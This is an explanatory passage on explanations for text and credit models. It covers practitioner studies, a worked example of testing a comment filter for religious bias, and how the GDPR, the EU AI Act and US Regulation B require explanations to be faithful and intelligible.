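Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were the main users of explanations, typically to debug a model or check it before release. The people affected by the model's decisions seldom saw them. Some organisations worried that an explanation would expose a misleading correlation or reveal private data. Others couldn't produce one quickly enough. One insurer wanted to show each driver which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long and often picked out unusual customers who had little in common with that driver.

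Two of the documented cases involved text. The organisation that explained credit-risk models also used integrated gradients to highlight the words that led a model to flag a review as malicious. Content moderators saw the highlights and could check the reason for the flag against the review. The second organisation used a model to label forum posts as positive or negative. Its quality team ranked the words in a post by their gradients, then altered the top-ranked words until the label changed. This measured how easily a small edit could make the model mislabel a post, but the people who wrote the posts received no explanation.

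Dhaini and colleagues' participants talked much more about winning users' trust than participants in the earlier study did. This doesn't show that companies now give explanations to the people affected, because Dhaini and colleagues asked why practitioners wanted explanations, while the earlier researchers asked who received them.

Neither study describes an explanation that led an organisation to withhold or restrict a text model. In the closest case, an explanation showed a company that its video detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. Partly to avoid such problems, the company began training separate models for features that experts considered important and combining their results with a simpler model. The study doesn't report whether the new design made fewer errors.

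### Decisions that an explanation can inform

An explanation can contribute to at least five decisions about a deployed model, but each also needs evidence of another kind:

| Decision | What an explanation can contribute | What should confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Words or attributes to test | Error rates, and predictions on texts with those words swapped |
| Restriction | Kinds of text where the model relies on a poor cue | Error rates on those texts |
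| Retraining | A cue to discourage in training | The same tests on the new model |
| Human review | Predictions that rely heavily on a group word | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
| Appeal | The likely reason for one person's result | Predictions on altered versions of that person's text |

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that explanations are more useful for choosing which predictions people should review than for choosing which model to release.

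### From a suspicious rationale to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper's classifier automatically hides any comment whose predicted probability of being toxic is at least 0.5. It gives "Our mosque is collecting winter coats on Saturday" a probability of 0.74. A moderator reviewing hidden comments runs occlusion, which gives "mosque" a score of 0.49 and every other word less than 0.05.

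The rationale is implausible, but it may be faithful. Removing "mosque" would lower the probability to 0.25, but part of that drop could come from leaving the sentence ungrammatical, so the moderator replaces the word. The probability is 0.21 with "church" and 0.18 with "library", so "mosque" did cause the classifier to hide this comment.

One comment can't show how common the problem is. The newspaper's developers collect 400 harmless comments that mention mosques or Muslims, without looking at how the classifier treated them. They leave out comments that would make no sense with a different religion, then run each one as written and with Christian terms instead:

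| | Hidden with Christian terms | Shown with Christian terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden as written | 16 | 56 |
| Shown as written | 4 | 324 |

The classifier hides 72 of the comments (18 per cent) as written, but only 20 (5 per cent) with Christian terms. The decision changes for 60 comments, and in 56 of those the classifier hides only the Muslim version. If religion made no difference, the changes should split about evenly between the two versions, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

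The developers also need to know what the classifier does well. It catches 160 of 200 hateful comments about Muslims, or 80 per cent. Deleting all religious words from the input might reduce the false alarms, but Kennedy and colleagues found that deleting group words made their classifier miss more hateful posts.

The newspaper decides to stop automatically hiding comments about Islam and instead send those the classifier flags to a moderator. Suppose it receives 300 harmless and 50 hateful comments about Islam each day. The classifier will flag about 54 of the harmless ones (18 per cent of 300) and 40 of the hateful ones (80 per cent of 50). At one minute each, checking all 94 takes just over an hour and a half. The drawback is that hateful comments will stay visible for longer. Moderators could judge each comment before they see the classifier's score, to limit over-reliance on it.

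Meanwhile, the developers retrain the classifier with a penalty on its reliance on religious words. Before testing it, they set two conditions for returning to automatic hiding. The rates at which it hides the two versions of the harmless comments must differ by no more than 3 percentage points, and the share of hateful comments it catches must fall by no more than 2 points. On a new set of comments, the retrained model hides 7 per cent of the harmless ones as written and 5 per cent with Christian terms, and catches 79 per cent of the hateful ones. It meets both conditions, so automatic hiding resumes.

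The rationale helped the developers choose the right test, but they based their decision on the test's results. If only a few of the classifier's decisions had changed in the test, about equally in each direction, the developers would have had little reason to restrict it, however bad "mosque" looked as a reason. If the new model had caught only 65 per cent of the hateful comments, the newspaper would have had to decide how large a reduction in wrongly hidden comments justified missing more hateful ones, which an explanation can't settle.

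The newspaper could also give the person who wrote about winter coats a better explanation than a highlighted word. It could tell them that the filter hid the comment because of the word "mosque", and that the same comment about a church would have stayed up. The newspaper has checked this by running the model.

### Explaining an automated decision in Europe

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), recommended a similar kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough.

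The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least when they are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019, but the parties then disagreed about what the company still had to disclose.

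There was also reason to doubt that the information was accurate. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a second Austrian court recommended that the company give her the data used, the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also recommended that it give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

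According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its February 2025 ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also let the person challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

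To meet this duty, an explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. A clear account of reasons that played no part in the decision wouldn't describe what the company applied. A complete list of model parameters would be accurate but wouldn't help the customer understand the decision.

The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. With x as the original case and f as the model's decision, it is:

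counterfactual = the case c closest to x for which f(c) ≠ f(x)

A lender might use a counterfactual explanation to tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations liked counterfactuals because people understand them easily. But the most similar case with a different outcome may be impossible, such as the same applicant being ten years younger, so one organisation let experts rule out changes that made no sense.

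A company can check a counterfactual by running the model again, but even a true one can leave out something important. Suppose a model refuses a loan but would have approved it if the applicant's debts had been slightly lower, or if the application hadn't mentioned a religion. An explanation that mentions only the debts is true but hides the effect of religion. It would fall short of the court's standard because the applicant wouldn't learn that the model had used religion. The omission is especially serious because the GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on religion or ethnicity only in limited circumstances.

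### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU AI Act adds two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, called the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output.

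According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

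In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It didn't postpone or amend Article 86. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the remaining provisions began to apply, so Article 86 is formally in force.

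Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act also doesn't apply to operators of high-risk systems in use before the new dates unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover the credit model it uses today, though a court might disagree. In the meantime, the GDPR right applies if the decision is fully automated.

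Both articles require intelligibility, but neither explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful. However, it is hard to see how a false explanation could be "meaningful", and the CJEU's reading of similar wording in the GDPR supports a stricter interpretation. Article 13 also supports this interpretation, since a deployer who receives misleading highlights can't interpret the output properly.

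The newspaper's comment filter isn't among the uses in Annex III, so neither article would apply to it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, generally requires platforms to give users reasons for removing or restricting their posts.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower duty that puts more weight on faithfulness. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to request them. Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

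The reason must be true and specific, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though the applicant can't learn from it whether the residence was too short or how much longer it should have been.

For a neural network, the choice of attribution method can affect which reasons an applicant receives. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often identified different factors as the most important in predictions about borrowers. A lender that lists the top four factors from LIME could therefore send different reasons than a lender that uses SHAP on the same model and application. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for identifying the principal reasons.

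| Duty | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, it must describe what the company actually applied | Yes, to the person affected |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Probably, but not explicitly | Yes, to the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, but not explicitly | Yes, to the person affected |
| US Regulation B | Yes, the reasons must be those actually considered | Partly, because the lender needn't explain how they counted |

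### Checking that an explanation is true

A person who receives an explanation usually can't test whether it's faithful, because that requires access to the model. The expert in the Austrian case tried to solve this with the list of comparable scores. The CJEU left disputes over trade secrets and other people's data to the data protection authority or a court, which must see the information and decide how much of it the customer may have. The GDPR also lets an authority demand any information it needs from the company, so the authority could ask for tests of the model on altered applications. These would be more informative than highlighted words chosen by the company.

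Companies may need sensitive data to run some of these tests themselves. The newspaper could swap religious words without knowing anything about its commenters, but it would need to know their religion to compare error rates between Muslim and Christian commenters. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act gave only suppliers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that legal basis to deployers and to other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases where the data are strictly necessary.

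None of these laws sets a minimum comprehensiveness score or any other numerical standard of faithfulness. Industry participants in Dhaini and colleagues' study found the AI Act's requirements hard to interpret and wanted precise specifications. But a fixed score would be a poor legal test, because deletion scores such as comprehensiveness depend on the model as well as the explanation. A lender would have stronger evidence if it could show that changing the stated reason changes the decision and that changing the applicant's religion does not.
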